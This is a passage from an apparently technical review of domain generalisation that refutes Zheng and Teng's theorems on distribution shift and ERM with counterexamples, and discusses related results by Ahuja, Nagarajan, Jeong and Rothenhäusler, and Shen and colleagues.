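For a fixed number of domains, the typical weight first rises and then falls as the spread $\tau$ grows. It is about $0.10/\sqrt E$ when $\tau=0.1$, $0.35/\sqrt E$ when $\tau=0.7$, and $0.16/\sqrt E$ when $\tau=3$. More varied slopes make the average slope less likely to be near zero, but they also make $z_2$ a poorer predictor in the pool. The second effect is stronger only when the slopes vary a lot.

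If $s_0$ is not zero, the weight approaches a limit that more domains can't reduce:

$$w_2\to\frac{s_0\,b}{\tau^2(\gamma^2a+b)+s_0^2b+c}.$$

When all the slopes have the same sign, their average can't be zero, so some bias always remains. For slopes spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5, the limit is 0.46, compared with 0.50 if every slope is 1. The cow example is probably similar. If cows stand on grass more often than camels do in every country, adding photographs from a hundred more countries won't make the background uninformative.

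Correlations can also share a common part without all having the same sign. Jeong and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Out-of-distribution generalization under random, dense distributional shifts*, model each training domain as a random distortion of one target distribution. They divide the possible data into $m$ small regions and multiply the probability of each region by a random weight. They prove that for large $m$, the averages of any function $\phi$ in the different domains are jointly normal around its average in the target distribution. The covariance between the averages in domains $k$ and $k'$ is $\Sigma^W_{kk'}\mathrm{Var}(\phi)/m$, where the matrix $\Sigma^W$ records how strongly the random weights vary together.

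This result can be applied to the pooled bias by setting $\phi=x_j\varepsilon$ and assuming that its mean is zero in the target distribution. If every domain has the same shift strength $v$ and every pair of domains has correlation $\rho$, the average over the domains has variance

$$\frac{v\,\mathrm{Var}(\phi)}{m}\left(\frac1E+\Big(1-\frac1E\Big)\rho\right).$$

With independent shifts ($\rho=0$), the variance falls as $1/E$, as before. With $\rho=0.2$, ten domains reduce it to 28% of its value for one domain, and it stays above 20% however many domains are added. Negative correlations make it fall faster than $1/E$.

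Real domains can have correlated shifts. Jeong and Rothenhäusler treated 44 types of human tissue as domains and measured how 1,000 random pairs of genes varied together in each. For one pair of tissues, the measurements from one tissue explained 71% of the variation in those from the other, while for another pair they explained only 2%.

Unlike in the invariant setting, the relation between inputs and label in their model also shifts at random, so there may be no exactly invariant predictor. Averaging then brings ERM towards the best predictor for the target distribution. That predictor is free of spurious features only if the target distribution is also free of them.

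### Zheng and Teng's Proposition 1

Zheng and Teng give a more direct guarantee. Their Assumption 2 requires the causal relation between $X^e$ and $Y^e$ to be linear and to stay the same when the domain or "other latent variables" in $X^e$ change. They explain that this rules out confounders, mediators and anything else that could affect the link from the causes to the label, and that the inputs must include all the causes of $Y$. They conclude in Proposition 1 that, under this assumption, the pooled least-squares solution is an invariant predictor, even with a single domain.

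Taken literally, Assumption 2 holds in Zheng and Teng's Example 1. The only cause of $y$ is $z_1$, which is among the inputs. The relation $y=\gamma z_1+\varepsilon_1$ holds in every domain, and there is no confounder or mediator. Zheng and Teng also introduce the assumption as describing data with a structure similar to Example 1. But they calculate that least squares puts a weight of $b/(b+c)$ on $z_2$, a feature caused by the label, so on this reading the proposition is false.

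The first step of Zheng and Teng's proof is mistaken. It replaces the probability of each label given its causes, $P(Y_i\mid \mathrm{PA}(Y_i))$, with the probability given all the inputs, $P(Y_i\mid X_i;\theta)$. This is valid only if the other inputs give no further information about the label once its causes are known, but an effect of the label does give more. For example, if $z_1$ predicts a $y$ of 2 and $z_2$ is 5, then $y$ is probably above 2. Their next step, showing that maximising this likelihood with Gaussian noise is the same as least squares, is correct.

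The proposition does hold if Assumption 2 means that, in every domain, $Y$ is independent of all the other inputs given its causes. This excludes features that are effects of the label or share an unobserved cause with it. It allows features that are only correlated with the causes, such as the background when people label by shape alone. Every feature is then uncorrelated with the noise, so the pooled bias is zero. The weaker condition $\mathbb E[x^e\varepsilon^e]=0$ in every domain is also enough.

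On this reading, Proposition 1 is a standard fact about regression and does not support the claim about distribution shift. Zheng and Teng acknowledge that it sets aside their main argument about data distributions, and that few real situations satisfy Assumption 2. Medical diagnosis, one of the examples they suggest, is doubtful. Symptoms and test results are usually effects of a disease, so a model that predicts the disease from them has the same structure as Example 1.

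### Ahuja and colleagues' comparison of ERM and IRM

Ahuja and colleagues make the same distinction and ask how much data each method needs in each case. The first case is *covariate shift*, where the distribution of the inputs changes between domains but the average label for a given input does not. The second includes *anti-causal* data, where some inputs are effects of the label, and *confounded* data, where an unobserved factor influences both the label noise and an input.

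Their formulas give sample sizes sufficient for success with probability at least $1-\delta$ when the learner chooses from a finite set of $|\mathcal H|$ predictors. $L$ and $L'$ bound the loss and its gradient, $\nu$ is the permitted excess error over the best predictor in the set, and $\xi$ is how much IRM may violate its invariance constraint.

| Setting | Examples for ERM | Examples for IRM | Does ERM approach the invariant predictor? |
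|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | $\frac{8L^2}{\nu^2}\log\frac{2\lvert\mathcal H\rvert}{\delta}$ | $\max\big\{\frac{8L^2}{\nu^2}\log\frac{4\lvert\mathcal H\rvert}{\delta},\ \frac{16L'^4}{\xi^2}\log\frac{2}{\delta}\big\}$ | Yes |
| Confounded or anti-causal | $\frac{8L^2}{\nu^2}\log\frac{2\lvert\mathcal H\rvert}{\delta}$ | $\frac{16L'^4}{\xi^2}\log\frac{2\lvert\mathcal H\rvert}{\delta}$ | No, except when biases cancel |

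Under covariate shift, ERM and IRM need almost the same amount of data when the set of predictors is large, because the second term for IRM does not grow with $|\mathcal H|$. For example, with a million predictors, $L=L'=1$, $\nu=\xi=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, about 14,000 examples are enough for ERM and 14,600 for IRM. The result requires the correct predictor to be in the set and every domain to cover the same range of inputs, but the domains don't have to be far apart.

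In the confounded and anti-causal cases, ERM's formula is unchanged, but ERM approaches the biased predictor. To prove this for linear models, Ahuja and colleagues evaluate the gradient of the pooled loss at the invariant predictor. This gradient equals, up to a constant factor, $\sum_e\pi^e\,\mathbb E[x^e\varepsilon^e]$, where $\pi^e$ is the share of examples from domain $e$. The same sum appears in the pooled bias formula. Unless the sum is zero, ERM can reduce its training loss by moving away from the invariant predictor.

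IRM's coefficients come within $\sqrt\xi$ of the invariant ones, but only with enough suitably varied domains. For linear models, the number of domains required grows in proportion to the number of features. Rosenfeld and colleagues likewise find that IRM relies on spurious features in their classification model when there are too few domains, so IRM may not do better than ERM even when ERM is biased.

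Ahuja and colleagues tested the distinction on coloured digits, where the task is to tell digits below five from the rest. In the original version, they flipped 25% of the labels at random, then chose a colour that agreed with the resulting label 90% of the time in one training domain, 80% in the other and 10% in the test domain. The colour is an effect of the label, so it contains information about the flips that the digit's shape lacks.

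The covariate-shift version leaves the labels unchanged and colours the digits at random. It then keeps each picture with a probability that depends on whether its colour agrees with its label. This produces the same agreement rates of 90%, 80% and 10%, but the shape determines the label and the colour adds no further information. In a confounded version, the colour depends on the random flip and not on the label. A fourth version mixes the confounded and anti-causal mechanisms.

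ERM and IRM were trained on 1,000 to 60,000 examples, with ten trials at each size. Under covariate shift, neither method was clearly better. In the other three versions of the dataset, IRM had lower test error, and ERM did badly at every sample size. On the confounded digits, ERM's error was about 70% and IRM's was about 45%, only slightly better than guessing.

The mechanism behind the correlation between colour and label can explain why ERM kept up with IRM in only one of the two versions, covariate-shift and anti-causal. Both versions have the same agreement rates between colour and label, so the difference in those rates between training domains can't explain it.

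### Trained networks that miss the pooled optimum

All these guarantees concern the best predictor on the pooled distribution, but a network trained by gradient descent on a finite sample may learn a different one. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, show that classifiers can rely on a spurious feature even when the invariant features predict the label perfectly and the classifier could ignore the spurious one without losing accuracy.

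Nagarajan and colleagues identify two causes, both in linear classifiers. The first, *geometric skew*, concerns which classifier training selects when many can separate the training data without error. In that case, long training by gradient descent tends towards the *max-margin* classifier, the one with the smallest weights that still gets every example right by a margin of at least 1. They observed in image data that fitting more examples requires larger weights, probably because a larger sample contains more hard cases.

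This makes the shortcut cheap. Suppose that most cows are on grass and most camels are on sand. The classifier can use the background for this majority and needs the animal's shape only for the few exceptions. Let $r$ be the size of the weights needed to classify the exceptions by shape, divided by the size needed to classify everything by shape. For a background feature with values 1 and −1, the weight $w_{\rm sp}$ on the background satisfies

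$$1-2\sqrt r\;\le\; w_{\rm sp}\;\le\;\frac1r-1.$$

If $r=0.01$, the weight is at least 0.8. Reversing the background then lowers an example's score by at least 1.6, so any example that had a margin of 1 is misclassified. As $r$ approaches 1, the upper bound forces the weight to zero.

The second cause, *statistical skew*, appears even when the max-margin classifier ignores the background. At the start of training, all examples have about the same influence, so the first steps push the weight on the background up in proportion to $2p-1$, where $p$ is the share of pooled examples whose background agrees with the label. Later steps could undo this, but by then the gradients are small. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that after training time $t$, the background's contribution to the score, relative to that of the invariant features, is at most of order

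$$\frac{\ln\frac{p}{1-p}}{\ln t},$$

and they give a lower bound that also falls only as $1/\ln t$. At that rate, halving the background's relative contribution after 1,000 steps would take a million steps.

They isolated this effect in neural networks by making two copies of each image, one where a spurious feature agreed with the label and one where it disagreed. They then duplicated the agreeing copies until these outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplication adds no new points to fit, so it leaves the max-margin classifier unchanged. It still made the networks rely more on the spurious feature, both on handwritten digits and on CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs.

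Pooled training can therefore fail under covariate shift even though its ideal solution is invariant. A larger spread across the training domains does not help if it leaves $p$ unchanged. Balancing the pool is more promising, because the bound on statistical skew is zero at $p=1/2$ and geometric skew also shrinks as $p$ approaches $1/2$.

Empirical risk minimisation may still fail even when a visible feature is unrelated to the label in training. Nagarajan and colleagues trained a network to tell cats from dogs in pictures that were mostly bluish, with a greenish minority, and the tint was unrelated to the animal. When they made all the test pictures greenish, accuracy fell by at least 20%. They traced the drop to a correlation, invisible to a person, between the label and part of the difference between two colour channels.

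## The proposed upper bounds and their proofs

Whether Proposition 1 holds does not depend on how far apart the training domains are, so Zheng and Teng's claim that the shift itself helps rests on two theorems and a corollary. Theorem 1 covers labels without noise, and Theorem 2 covers binary labels with limited noise. Each theorem gives an upper bound on the share of training domains where a predictor is far from the best one, and the bound falls as a measure of shift rises.

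Both theorems are false as stated. The proofs treat a lower bound as an upper bound, and simple examples violate the inequalities.

### Theorem 1: labels without noise

Suppose there are $E$ training domains with distributions $P_1,\dots,P_E$. Each domain has a labelling function $s_i$ such that $Y=s_i(X)$ with probability one under $P_i$. The learner chooses its predictor from a set $\mathcal H$ that contains every $s_i$. The theorem also assumes that, for some $\alpha>0$, $\mathrm{KL}(P_i;P_j)\le\alpha$ for all $i$ and $j$.

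The distance $d(h,h')$ is the average of $|h(X)-h'(X)|$ over some distribution $\mu$ of inputs, or the share of disagreements for yes-or-no classifiers. Theorem 1 states that for any estimate $\hat s$ in $\mathcal H$ and any small tolerance $\varepsilon\ge 0$, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\frac1E\sum_{i=1}^{E}\mathbf 1\{d(\hat s,s_i)\ge\varepsilon\}\;\le\;(1-\sigma)+\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2E}},\qquad \sigma=\frac{\alpha+\log 2}{\log(E-1)},$$

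provided that $\alpha\le\log\frac{E-1}{2}$, or equivalently $E\ge 2e^{\alpha}+1$. The logarithms are natural. The indicator $\mathbf 1\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the condition in the braces holds and 0 otherwise, so the left side is the share of domains where $\hat s$ is at least $\varepsilon$ away from the labelling function. On the right, $1-\sigma$ falls as $\alpha$ rises, and the square root is an allowance for chance.

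For example, when $E=1{,}001$, $\alpha=5$ and $\delta=0.05$, $\sigma=(5+0.69)/6.91=0.82$ and the allowance for chance is $\sqrt{3.00/2002}=0.04$, so the bound is about 0.21. If the theorem were true, any predictor would have a 95% chance of being close to the labelling function in at least 79% of the domains. The table gives more values, all with $\delta=0.05$.

| Domains $E$ | $\alpha$ | $1-\sigma$ | Bound |
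|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 3 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| 1,001 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| 1,001 | 3 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| 1,001 | 5 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| 1,001 | 6.2 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| 1,000,001 | 3 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

Zheng and Teng read the formula as showing that shift is necessary. With many domains and $\alpha$ equal to zero, the bound is close to 1 and so rules nothing out. The bound goes to zero as domains are added if $\alpha$ is as large as the condition allows. They conclude that $\alpha$ "should be as large as possible within the given bound".

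However, $\alpha$ is only an upper limit on the divergences, which can be much smaller. A thousand and one almost identical domains satisfy the assumption with $\alpha=6.2$, so the theorem would give them the same bound of 0.04 as domains whose divergences are close to 6.2. Even if the theorem were true, it could not show that shift is needed.

The table also shows that adding domains while keeping $\alpha=3$ worsens the bound, from 0.19 with 42 domains to 0.73 with about a million. This is hard to reconcile with Zheng and Teng's conclusion from their regression test that more domains help.

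The paper lists three limitations. The bounds ignore the number of examples in each domain and how rich the set $\mathcal H$ is, and they require $E\ge 2e^\alpha+1$. This requirement is severe, since $\alpha=5$ requires at least 298 domains and $\alpha=10$ at least 44,054.

None of Zheng and Teng's own datasets meets the requirement. With two domains, as in their coloured-digit tests, $\log(E-1)$ is zero and $\sigma$ is undefined. With three, as in D1, $\alpha$ would have to be zero. The thirty domains of D2 allow an $\alpha$ of at most 2.67, but the noise in a single spurious feature alone separates the noisiest and least noisy domains by at least 12.8. They acknowledge that they did not strictly enforce the requirement, because the experiments were meant to test their general argument rather than the theorems.

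### Theorem 2: labels with Massart noise

Theorem 2 allows the label to be uncertain. Let $\eta(x)$ be the probability that the label is 1 when the input is $x$. The *Massart noise* condition requires

$$|2\eta(x)-1|\ge m\quad\text{for every }x,$$

which keeps $\eta(x)$ at least $m/2$ away from one half. With $m=0.86$, for instance, one label has a probability of at least 93% at every input. With $m=0$ there is no restriction, and with $m=1$ there is no noise. The *Bayes classifier* picks the likelier label at each input, which gives the lowest possible error.

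This condition was originally used to show how fast ERM learns from a single distribution. *Risk bounds for statistical learning* (Massart and Nédélec, 2006) considers $n$ independent examples and a set of classifiers that contains the Bayes classifier. The richness of the set is measured by its Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension $V$, the largest number of inputs that its classifiers can label in every possible way. Without the condition, ERM's extra error over the Bayes classifier is of order $\sqrt{V/n}$ in the worst case. With a large enough $m$, it is at most of order $V/(nm)$, up to a logarithmic factor. Quadrupling $n$ halves the first quantity and quarters the second. Theorem 2 does not involve $n$ or $V$.

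Theorem 2 has the same form as Theorem 1, with each domain's Bayes classifier in place of its labelling function and with the ceiling

$$\alpha_m=\frac{2\beta m^2}{1-m^2}$$

in place of $\alpha$. Here $\beta$ is an upper limit on the distance between any two predictors in $\mathcal H$. Two yes-or-no classifiers can't disagree on more than all of the inputs, so $\beta=1$ is always a valid choice. It describes the set of predictors and not the domains, although Zheng and Teng later call it a measure of shift.

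The ceiling comes from a formula that Massart and Nédélec prove for a special case. If all domains have the same distribution of inputs, and $\eta$ takes only the values $(1+m)/2$ and $(1-m)/2$, then two domains with Bayes classifiers $t$ and $s$ satisfy

$$\mathrm{KL}(P_t;P_s)=m\,\log\!\Big(\frac{1+m}{1-m}\Big)\,d(t,s).$$

Zheng and Teng's proof applies this formula to all domains that satisfy the Massart condition, but the formula does not hold for all of them. For example, two domains with the same Bayes classifier but different input distributions have a positive divergence, while the formula gives zero. The mistake matters little because the theorem also assumes the ceiling directly.

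A more serious problem for the thesis is that, where the formula holds, a larger divergence means the domains' Bayes classifiers disagree on more inputs. This makes it harder for any single predictor to be close to all of them. With $m=0.86$, a divergence of 0.22 corresponds to disagreement on 10% of inputs, and a divergence of 1.11 to disagreement on half of them.

### What Fano's lemma bounds

The term $1-\sigma$ comes from Fano's lemma, a result about guessing. Someone picks one of $M$ known distributions at random and draws data from it, and a guesser tries to name the distribution. Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, give the standard form:

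$$\Pr[\text{wrong guess}]\;\ge\;1-\frac{I+\log 2}{\log M}.$$

The term $\log M$ measures the guesser's uncertainty before seeing any data, and the *mutual information* $I$ measures how much the guess reveals about the true choice. A guesser who is usually right must have removed most of the initial uncertainty.

Mutual information is never larger than the largest KL divergence between two of the distributions, so if all the divergences are at most $\alpha$, a guess is wrong with probability at least $1-(\alpha+\log2)/\log M$. Zheng and Teng use a version from the statistician Lucien Birgé that has $M-1$ in place of $M$. With one distribution per domain, this lower bound equals $1-\sigma$.

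The third column of the table above therefore gives a lower bound on the error rate for guessing a domain. With 1,001 domains and $\alpha=1$, every method of guessing is wrong at least 75% of the time on average. With $\alpha=6.2$, the lemma guarantees only that every method is wrong at least 0.2% of the time. The actual error rate can be much higher. If the domains are almost identical, they still satisfy $\alpha=6.2$, but no method can do much better than picking one at random, which is wrong 99.9% of the time.

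This also explains why the bound gets worse as domains are added, since the right distribution is harder to pick from a larger set.

Statisticians use the lemma to prove that something is impossible. Scarlett and Cevher show that any method needs at least nine yes-or-no observations to identify one of 1,000 possibilities with at most a 5% chance of error. Massart and Nédélec use a related result by Birgé in the same way. They construct many classifiers that differ greatly but whose data are hard to distinguish, and conclude that no learning method can be accurate on all of them. They prove their upper bounds on ERM's error separately, by bounding how far average losses in a sample can deviate from their expected values.

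### How the proof turns a lower bound into an upper bound

Zheng and Teng's proof of Theorem 1 has four steps, and the proof of Theorem 2 repeats them.

1. Treat the predictor $\hat s$ as a guess about which domain the data came from. By Fano's lemma, the average probability that $\hat s\ne s_i$ is at least $1-\sigma$.
2. Replace "$\hat s\ne s_i$" with "$d(\hat s,s_i)\ge\varepsilon$" and keep the same lower bound.
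3. Let $Z_i$ be 1 if $d(\hat s,s_i)\ge\varepsilon$ and 0 otherwise, and let $\bar Z$ be the average of the $Z_i$. Apply Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an observed average can exceed its expected value. With probability at least $1-\delta$,
$$\bar Z\le\mathbb E[\bar Z]+\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2E}}.$$
4. Replace $\mathbb E[\bar Z]$ with $1-\sigma$.

Step 4 invalidates the proof. It would be valid if $\mathbb E[\bar Z]$ were at most $1-\sigma$, but the bound claimed in the earlier steps is that it is *at least* $1-\sigma$. In the example with $\alpha=5$, $1-\sigma$ is 0.18 and the allowance for chance is 0.04. An expected value of 0.9 is consistent with the first three steps and allows $\bar Z$ to be as high as 0.94, but the proof's upper bound on $\bar Z$ is 0.21.

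Hoeffding's inequality also limits how far an average can fall below its expected value. If the other steps had been sound, the proof could have used this to show that $\bar Z$ is probably at least $1-\sigma$ minus the allowance for chance. That would set a minimum on the share of domains where the predictor fails, which is the opposite of what Zheng and Teng set out to prove.

The other steps have problems too. Hoeffding's inequality in step 3 needs independent terms, but every $Z_i$ depends on the same predictor $\hat s$. Suppose all domains share one labelling function and training produces a good predictor half the time and a bad one otherwise. The $Z_i$ are then all 0 or all 1, so $\bar Z$ equals 1 half the time, however many domains there are. Wrongly applying Hoeffding's inequality to 1,001 such terms would put $\bar Z$ below 0.54 with 95% probability.

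Step 2 replaces the event $\hat s\ne s_i$ with $d(\hat s,s_i)\ge0.2$, and the lower bound may not hold for the new event. A predictor that differs from $s_i$ on 1% of inputs satisfies the first condition but not the second. Some versions of Fano's inequality allow approximate guesses, such as those in *Distance-based and continuum Fano inequalities with applications to statistical estimation* (2013), but they give weaker bounds. In Scarlett and Cevher's version, $\log M$ becomes $\log(M/N)$, where $N$ is the largest number of candidates within the tolerance of a single guess. With 1,000 candidates and at most one nat of information, the lower bound on the error probability falls from 75% for exact guesses to 63% if ten candidates can be within the tolerance of the same guess.

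Step 1 wrongly treats two tasks as one. In Fano's lemma, the data come from one hidden distribution and the task is to identify it. In domain generalisation, the learner has data from all the training domains and needs one predictor that works in each of them. Zheng and Teng write that they are "essentially the same", but a learner can do one very well and fail at the other, as the counterexample to Theorem 2 shows.

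### A counterexample to Theorem 1

A faulty proof can still have a true conclusion, so the statements need checking directly. The quickest check is to set $\varepsilon=0$, which the theorem allows. A distance is never negative, so $d(\hat s,s_i)\ge 0$ always holds and the left side is 1. The right side can be as low as 0.04, so the upper bound can fail.

Requiring $\varepsilon$ to be positive would avoid this problem, but the assumptions of Theorem 1 would still force all the domains to share a single labelling function. To see why, take two domains with labelling functions $s_1$ and $s_2$. In domain 2, the event $Y\neq s_2(X)$ has probability zero. If it had positive probability in domain 1, the divergence $\mathrm{KL}(P_1;P_2)$ would be infinite, which the theorem rules out. So in domain 1 the label equals both $s_1(X)$ and $s_2(X)$ with probability one, and the two functions agree on almost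 every input in that domain. The same argument with the domains swapped shows that they also agree on almost every input in domain 2.

If $\mu$ describes inputs from the training domains, a predictor is equally far from every $s_i$. The left side is either 0 or 1, and it is 1 for any predictor that is wrong often enough.

One example has 1,001 collections of animal pictures. In each collection, half the pictures show cows and half show camels, and the label is the animal. Within each collection, brightness is independent of the animal and normally distributed with variance 1. Its mean rises from 0 to 3 in even steps across the collections.

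The KL divergence between two collections is half the squared difference of their means, so it is at most 4.5, which is below the limit of $\log 500=6.21$. With $\alpha=4.5$ and $\delta=0.05$, the theorem's bound is 0.29.

The predictor that answers "cow" for every picture is wrong on half of the pictures in every collection, so with $\varepsilon=0.2$ the left side is 1. Nothing here is random, so the theorem's allowance for a 5% chance of failure does not help.

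A different reading of the formula makes the theorem true but uninformative. Zheng and Teng define the labelling functions as a set and write the left side as a sum over that set, although their proof sums over the domains. If functions that always agree count only once, the set has one member and the left side is at most $1/E$. For $\delta=0.05$ and any permitted $E$, this bound is smaller than the allowance for chance, so the inequality holds for every predictor, including the one that always outputs "cow".

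Zheng and Teng state that their results hold for any learning algorithm, "such as ERM or IRM", so it is no defence that nobody would train such a predictor. A bound that covers every estimator can't explain why ERM in particular does well, and it would make training unnecessary.

ERM succeeds in this example because the labels have no noise and the true labelling function is in $\mathcal H$. With unlimited data, ERM therefore finds a predictor that makes no errors on the pooled distribution. This holds for one collection or 1,001, and for any spread in brightness.

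A large shift between domains can help ERM when the training data from one domain also permit a perfect shortcut. If every cow in one country stands on grass and every camel on sand, a classifier that uses only the background makes no errors there. Adding a second country with the backgrounds swapped makes this shortcut fail on the pooled data, so ERM has to use the animal's shape. Theorem 1 does not cover this benefit because the KL divergence between the two countries is infinite.

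### A counterexample to Theorem 2

With noisy labels, the domains can have different Bayes classifiers even if all the divergences are finite, so one can refute Theorem 2 for every predictor at once, not just for a poorly chosen one.

1. **Choose the inputs.** Let each input be a string of 10 fair coin flips, written as zeros and ones. All 1,024 strings are equally likely in every domain.
2. **Choose the classifiers.** For each subset of the 10 positions, define a classifier that outputs 1 if the number of ones in those positions is odd, and 0 otherwise. There are 1,024 subsets, including the empty one. Any two of these classifiers disagree on exactly half of the strings.
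3. **Build the domains.** Pick 1,001 of the classifiers and make one domain for each. The label agrees with the domain's classifier with probability 0.93, so $m=0.86$ and the chosen classifier is the Bayes classifier.
4. **Check the assumptions.** With $\beta=1$, the ceiling is $\alpha_m=2(0.7396)/0.2604=5.68$, which is below the limit of 6.21. The divergence between any two domains is $0.86\times\log(1.86/0.14)\times 0.5=1.11$, which is below the ceiling.
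5. **Compute the bound.** Here $\sigma=(5.68+0.69)/6.91=0.92$. With $\delta=0.05$, the bound is $0.08+0.04$, or about 0.12.
6. **Compute the left side.** Set $\varepsilon=0.2$. If a predictor were within 0.2 of two of the classifiers, the triangle inequality would put those two within 0.4 of each other, but they are 0.5 apart. Every predictor is therefore far from at least 1,000 of the 1,001 classifiers, and the left side is at least 0.999.

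The theorem bounds the share of failures at 12%, but the true share is at least 99.9% for any predictor, however much data it learns from. ERM does especially badly here. If each of the 1,024 classifiers has a domain, then for each string except the one with ten zeros, exactly half of the classifiers output 1. In the pooled data, each of these strings is therefore equally likely to be labelled 0 or 1, so ERM can learn nothing about their labels.

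These domains have no invariant relation between inputs and labels, so no method could be expected to find one, but Theorem 2 does not assume that such a relation exists. The theorem would still fail if it also assumed that all domains share a Bayes classifier. If 7% of the labels in the animal pictures are replaced at random with the other animal, then $m=0.86$, the divergences are still at most 4.5, and the bound is again 0.12. The predictor that always answers "cow" disagrees with the shared Bayes classifier on half of the pictures in every domain, so the left side is 1.

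### Telling domains apart and predicting well in all of them

Fano's lemma supports the modest claim that when domains are close together, no method can reliably tell from a few examples which domain they came from. Identifying the domain this way requires a larger shift, but a large upper bound on the divergences is not enough to make it easy.

The coin-flip domains show that identifying the domain is a different task from learning a common predictor. Given one labelled string from an unknown domain, Fano's lemma shows that any guess of the domain is wrong at least 74% of the time on average, and the best guess is wrong about 99.8% of the time. With $n$ independent strings from the same domain, the divergence is $n$ times as large, so the lemma's lower bound on the error soon becomes trivial. A hundred strings are enough to identify the domain almost every time, because its own classifier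 agrees with about 93 of the labels and each of the others with about 50. Yet no single classifier works well in more than one of the domains.

Easily identifiable domains can even harm ERM, as in the earlier regression example, where a flexible model used a separate shortcut for each domain.

### The corollary about invariant predictors

The two theorems compare a predictor with the best one in each training domain, but Zheng and Teng's main claim is about an invariant predictor $\gamma^*$. Corollary 1, which they don't prove, is meant to connect the theorems to this claim. It states that $\hat s\approx\gamma^*$ if $\alpha$ or $\beta$ is sufficiently large within the limits of the theorems.

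Since the theorems are false, the corollary has no support. It would not follow even if they were true, because the best predictor in each training domain may rely on a spurious feature. In the original coloured digits, for example, shape is right 75% of the time in both training domains, while colour is right 90% of the time in the first and 80% in the second. When shape and colour disagree, colour is right 75% of the time in the first domain and 57% in the second, so the Bayes classifier follows colour in both.

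A classifier that uses only colour would match the Bayes classifier in any number of added training domains where colour predicts the label correctly between 80% and 90% of the time. The left side of Theorem 2 would then be zero for any positive $\varepsilon$, which is the best result the theorem could guarantee. But the classifier would be right only 10% of the time in the test domain.

Zheng and Teng partly allow for this in a remark. For noisy labels, they bound the distance from $\hat s$ to $\gamma^*$ by $\varepsilon+K$, where $K$ is the distance between the invariant predictor and the Bayes classifier. For the coloured digits, $K$ is 0.30 in the first training domain and 0.35 in the second, because shape and colour disagree that often. A predictor can meet this bound and still differ from the invariant one on about a third of the inputs. Zheng and Teng compute $K$ by dividing a KL divergence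 by a constant that depends only on $m$, so a larger divergence makes this bound weaker.

Zheng and Teng's paper in the AAAI proceedings contains the same theorems and corollary, but the proofs are in an appendix to the longer preprint. In his later paper on small samples, Zheng writes that the upper bound "relies on a strong assumption regarding distribution divergence", but he does not correct the theorems. Relaxing that assumption would not fix them, since the counterexamples satisfy it and the proof would still replace an expected value with its lower bound.

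## How far test domains may differ, and how many training domains are needed

Zheng and Teng's bounds fail, but other guarantees for unseen domains are sound. Some specify how far a test domain may differ from the training domains and bound the worst case. Others treat the training and test domains as random draws from one large population and address how many draws a learner needs.

### Shifts that pooled least squares withstands

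Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb (2023), in *Causality-oriented robustness*, prove a worst-case guarantee for linear models in which each variable is a linear function of its causes plus noise, and only the noise changes across domains. The noise terms of different variables may be correlated, which allows for hidden factors.

Let $S_e=\mathbb E[\varepsilon^e(\varepsilon^e)^\top]$ be the second-moment matrix of the noise in domain $e$, with one row for each input and one for the label. A linear predictor with weights $w$ makes the error $Y-w^\top X=a_w^\top\varepsilon^e$, where the vector $a_w$ depends on $w$ but not on the domain. Its mean squared error is therefore

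$$R_e(w)=a_w^\top S_e\,a_w .$$

One training domain, numbered 0, serves as a reference. Its noise must be no stronger than that of any other domain in any direction, so that $u^\top S_0u\le u^\top S_eu$ for every vector $u$. The shorthand for this is $S_0\preceq S_e$. Shen and colleagues' method, DRIG, minimises

$$R_0(w)+\kappa\,\big(\bar R(w)-R_0(w)\big),$$

where $\bar R$ is the average error over all training domains, including the reference, and the user chooses $\kappa\ge 0$. They prove that the resulting predictor has the lowest worst-case error of all linear predictors over the test domains whose noise $v$ satisfies

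$$\mathbb E[vv^\top]\;\preceq\; S_0+\kappa\,(\bar S-S_0),$$

where $\bar S$ is the average of the matrices $S_e$. The proof is short. The error in a test domain is $a_w^\top\mathbb E[vv^\top]a_w$, which is largest when the noise reaches the upper limit, and at that limit it equals the quantity that DRIG minimises.

With $\kappa=0$, DRIG is least squares on the reference domain alone. With $\kappa=1$, the reference terms cancel and DRIG is pooled least squares. So pooled least squares has the smallest worst-case error of any linear predictor over test domains whose noise is no stronger, in any direction, than the training average, though that error may still be large.

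Pooled least squares has this guarantee even without a reference domain, but larger values of $\kappa$ need one. For example, suppose there are two domains, and the noise variances of $X$ and $Y$ are 4 and 1 in domain 0, and 1 and 4 in the other. With $\kappa=3$, the upper limit on the variance of the noise in $X$ would be $4+3(2.5-4)=-0.5$, which is impossible to meet because a variance can't be negative. Shen and colleagues also give a weaker condition, under which a group of mildly shifted domains replaces the single reference domain.

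As $\kappa$ goes to infinity, DRIG converges to the causal coefficients if the shifts vary the inputs in every direction and leave the label's noise and the hidden factors unchanged. If the shifts also affect the label or the hidden factors, the limit is generally biased. If the shifts don't vary the inputs in some directions, many predictors satisfy DRIG's invariance condition, and DRIG selects the one that performs best in the reference domain.

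The formula also shows that if every difference $S_e-S_0$ becomes $k$ times as large, pooled least squares returns the predictor that DRIG with $\kappa=k$ would have found on the original data. Under the conditions in the last paragraph, ERM therefore approaches the causal predictor as the training shifts grow, in line with Zheng and Teng's thesis. As before, however, the benefit comes from the average noise $\bar S$, not from the differences between domains.

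### Protection in one direction only

Shen and colleagues illustrate the method with a single feature. In the reference domain $X=\varepsilon_x$ and $Y=2X+\varepsilon_y$. Both noise terms have variance 1, and a hidden factor gives them a covariance of 0.5. The second training domain adds an independent disturbance to $X$ with a mean square of 1.25. The causal slope is 2, and DRIG's slope is

$$2+\frac{0.5}{1+0.625\,\kappa},$$

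which is 2.50 for the reference domain alone, 2.31 for pooled least squares and 2.12 for $\kappa=5$.

If a test domain adds a disturbance with mean square $t$ to $X$, the causal rule has an error of 1 whatever $t$ is, while pooled least squares has an error of about $0.79+0.09\,t$. The guarantee for pooled least squares covers $t$ up to 0.625, which is half of 1.25 because half of the pooled data is undisturbed. Its error stays below that of the causal rule until $t$ reaches 2.25, and is higher for larger disturbances.

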